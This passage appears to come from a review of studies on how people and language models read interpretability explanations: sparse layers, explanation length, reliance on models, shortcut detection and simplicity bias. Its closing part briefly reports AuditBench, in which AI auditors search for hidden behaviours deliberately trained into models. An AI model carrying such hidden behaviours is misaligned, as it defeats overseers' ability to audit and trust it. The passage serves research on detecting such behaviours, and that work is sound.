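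*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) reports the clearest success. An ordinary final layer for ImageNet combines 2,048 features to score each class. Wong et al. replaced it with a sparse layer that uses 20 to 30 features per class. Annotators saw pictures illustrating five of the features used for a class, with their weights but without the class's name. They picked which of three photographs the network would score highest for that class. They were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the ordinary one, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

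Both groups saw five features, but those features covered different amounts of the model. In a related test on ImageNet, an ordinary network was right 58% of the time using only its ten highest-weighted features per class, and 55% of the time using only the remaining features. The sparse version was right 70% of the time with its top ten and 11% with the rest. A short list is therefore more informative when the model has little else to rely on. However, the explanations describe a model with a new final layer, and that model was about two percentage points less accurate on ImageNet than the original.

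*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) varied the length of the explanations in a study of 125 people. Three groups ticked the concepts they could see in a photograph of a place, and the explanation turned their ticks into scores for four possible classes. A fourth group saw example images instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts recognised | Model's answer predicted |
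|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

Quadrupling the number of concepts made people slower and less observant, but their predictions were about equally good. The study used only photographs for which ticking the concepts correctly would have given the model's answer, so all the errors came from the readers. When asked to trade simplicity against correctness, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% preferred 64. The decomposed language model has 205 active pieces on average, far more than these readers wanted.

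What makes an explanation longer also matters. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested people on rules for choosing meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so that nobody could use prior knowledge. Each extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, while each new concept added about six. People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept than when they defined a name for it and used the name. An analyst who shortens an explanation by defining a new term may therefore make it slower to read. Neither extra lines nor new concepts significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed.

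An explanation can also be too short to help. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, trained a model to classify film reviews from extracts of a chosen length. People then read only the extracts and guessed whether each review was positive. With 10% of the words, they were right 61% of the time, compared with 63% for randomly chosen words. Longer extracts worked better than random words, and the gains levelled off at around 40% of the text. One short extract included "life-affirming" but left out the "not" before it. As with the reduced questions and the photograph fragments, people needed more of the input than the model did.

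### Deciding how far to rely on a model

Being able to predict a model doesn't necessarily make people follow it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four preregistered experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and its weights were either shown or hidden. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price, so only the description of the model differed.

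In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. But their own price estimates were no closer to the model's than those of people who saw the eight-feature black box, even though they reported slightly more confidence in the model (a quarter of a point on a five-point scale). On ordinary apartments, people would have done better, on average, by accepting the model's price.

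The third experiment measured reliance more directly. People gave an estimate $u_1$, saw the model's prediction $m$, and gave a revised estimate $u_2$. The weight they put on the model's advice is

$$\frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}.$$

Someone who moves their estimate from \$800,000 to \$900,000 after seeing a prediction of \$1,000,000 has moved half the distance to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between the transparent two-feature model and the eight-feature black box.

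People also show trust when they choose one model over another. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) showed 796 people explanations of two models that predict Airbnb prices, and asked which would be more accurate in practice. One model had learned from New York listings and the other from Los Angeles listings. The test listings were all from New York, so the New York model was the right choice. Each explanation was a bar chart of the most important features, with the number of bars varying from 1 to 19 over ten trials. The researchers found no evidence that the number of bars affected people's choices. Its estimated effect was 0.02 on a log-odds scale, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.06.

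Some participants saw bars with random lengths, which contained no information about either model. The table shows how often each group chose correctly.

| Source of the bars | "Dense" data | "Sparse" data |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

"Sparse" here describes the data, so the top row doesn't show that people do better with sparse explanations, even meaningless ones. The sparse version had eight extra features, six of them categorical, and its explanations were no shorter. Dinu and colleagues suggest that people with random bars simply chose the model with the smaller displayed error, although the instructions warned against this. That strategy would be right in five of the ten dense trials and six of the ten sparse ones, very close to the observed 49.5% and 60.2%. They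 had not tested this possibility, but it shows why a study of explanations needs a placebo. Without the random bars, a reader might have credited SHAP with the whole difference between 69.5% and 50%.

### Noticing a mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also included apartments that the model would overprice. The model added \$350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was much too high. Anyone who saw that weight could have spotted the problem. Yet in the first two experiments, people who saw the weights corrected the price of this apartment less than people who saw a black box.

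Showing the weights caused the harm, and the number of features had no strong effect. The harm disappeared in the third experiment, where people wrote down their own estimate before they saw the model. The researchers suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the odd apartment, so in the fourth experiment they warned some participants that its combination of rooms was unusual. Transparency again made people worse at correcting the model if they got no warning, but it made no significant difference among those who were warned.

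An overseer could adopt both remedies with little effort by judging the case before she reads the explanation and having another system flag unusual inputs. A concept count might even add to the distraction. If she reads that the price depends on two sensible features, bathrooms and floor area, she has less reason to look at the bedrooms.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

The apartment buyers could see the odd combination of rooms, but a shortcut is harder to find when the reader doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues tested this case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image classifiers to rely on a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm this, they added the signal to images from other classes and checked that the classifier's prediction usually switched to the class associated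 with the signal.

They then asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and only some of the 200 knew about the possible shortcuts. SmoothGrad highlights influential pixels, TCAV scores how much a class depends on concepts that the user supplies, and the third method lists the training images that most influenced the prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

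| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Shortcut model, not told | Shortcut model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a hint, people who saw explanations of the shortcut model moved from 4 to 3, so they doubted the model but did not reject it. Only people who had both the hint and TCAV rejected it. TCAV needs the hint because it can test for a hospital tag only if somebody supplies "hospital tag" as a concept.

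If an image doesn't contain the tag, no explanation of that image can highlight it, so someone who inspects only clean images will probably see nothing wrong. On hand X-rays with the tag, the researchers also compared each pixel explanation with an ideal one that highlights only the tag, where a score of 1 means identical. The scores were 0.65 to 0.81 for a model that relied on the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 for a model that ignored it, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the second model used the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, which has no edges for a reader to notice.

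*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective for finding unknown shortcuts. But it scores the explanation methods themselves, and a difference between two explanations helps an overseer only if she notices it and knows what it means.

Wong and colleagues describe a case where reading a short list did help them find a fault. They examined a language model that other researchers had retrained to stop treating mentions of religion or nationality as signs of a toxic comment. With a sparse final layer, the model's features for "not toxic" were full of such words, which suggested that the retraining had reversed the bias instead of removing it. To test this, they added "christianity" to comments that the model had correctly called toxic. The verdict changed 74.4% of the time with the sparse layer and 62.2% with the original one, which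 confirmed that the original model had the fault too. They already knew that this kind of model had a problem with identity words, but they used the short list to decide what to test.

### Why one cause is more convincing than two

People may stop looking for faults too early because an explanation with one cause is satisfying. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to explain an alien's two symptoms. One disease caused both, and two others caused one each. When students had no information about how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease.

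She then gave other students the frequencies. In the most extreme version, 50 of 750 aliens had the single disease, while 610 and 620 had the other two. If the diseases are independent, about 504 aliens have both of the common ones, so that explanation is about ten times as likely as the single disease. Still, 39% of the students preferred the single disease. Across all the versions, students responded to the frequencies but behaved as if the simpler explanation had started out about four times as likely as the other.

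The preference also affected what people remembered. In a version where students saw the aliens one screen at a time, the pair of diseases was twice as likely as the single one. About 7% of the population had the single disease, but students who still chose it estimated 19%, while those who chose the pair estimated 8%.

The students' bias toward the single disease shrank when Lombrozo did the arithmetic for them. In a version where having the other two diseases together was one and a half times as likely, 61% chose the single disease when they had to work out how many aliens had both, but only 17% did when she told them the number. *How Does Explanatory Virtue Determine Probability Estimation?* also reports little or no effect of simplicity, and suggests that stating the joint probability suppressed the effect.

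The evidence on technical readers is weak. Lombrozo describes an earlier study of 20 computer science graduate students, who preferred the more complex explanation when it was more probable. But those students were told the probabilities and saw several versions of the problem, so they could easily guess the study's purpose. An investigator studying a network rarely knows such probabilities, for example how often models of this kind use a postcode alone and how often they combine income with debts. She is therefore closer to the students who had to work out the probabilities themselves.

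Her task also differs from the alien's diagnosis because she is explaining one decision instead of two symptoms. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found only a modest preference for one cause over two when the two jointly produced a single effect, as low income and large debts do in the postcode example. Pacer and Lombrozo, in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, found that people favour explanations with fewer unexplained causes, rather than fewer causes in total. People may therefore find a circuit with twelve parts that all follow from one cue more persuasive than a circuit with two unrelated cues. No experiment described here tested interpretability researchers on circuits, so the size of their bias is unknown.

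### AI systems as readers

Researchers increasingly test explanations on language models, which are cheaper than human participants. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict a text classifier's answers with and without explanations. The classifier had got half of the test cases wrong, so a reader who always chose the correct class would score 50%. Given only the class names, the language models scored above 70% on several datasets, apparently by solving the task themselves and making some of the same mistakes as the classifier.

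For three of the four language models, explanations improved the predictions only slightly, and their content sometimes made no difference. In one test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the main concept for "dentist" with words like "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another gave "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as a concept that counted against "dentist". The average score was 71.2% with either method.

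Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 0" stops a reader from solving the task directly, but it rewards explanations that reveal those names. The researchers added a dummy method that explains each prediction by naming the class, so that "Class 0" comes with the single concept "surgeon". These one-concept explanations scored higher than those of every real method, although they give no information about how the classifier decides.

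*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) guards against the first problem by comparing human and AI readers' predictions before and after they see an explanation. The earlier predictions show how much readers could already work out without it.

*AuditBench* (2026) reports that AI investigators looking for hidden behaviours do not always improve their findings when given tools that bring up relevant evidence. One tool let the agents have the model continue a piece of text, but they did not use it in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. A scripted version of the tool reliably exposed one group of behaviours, but agents using the unscripted version found them in only about 15% of runs. Other agents received transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool, and relied on them so heavily that they missed behaviours an agent without them would normally find.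 Researchers had trained all these behaviours into the models, and Karvonen and colleagues consider it unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours would also help with those that arise naturally.
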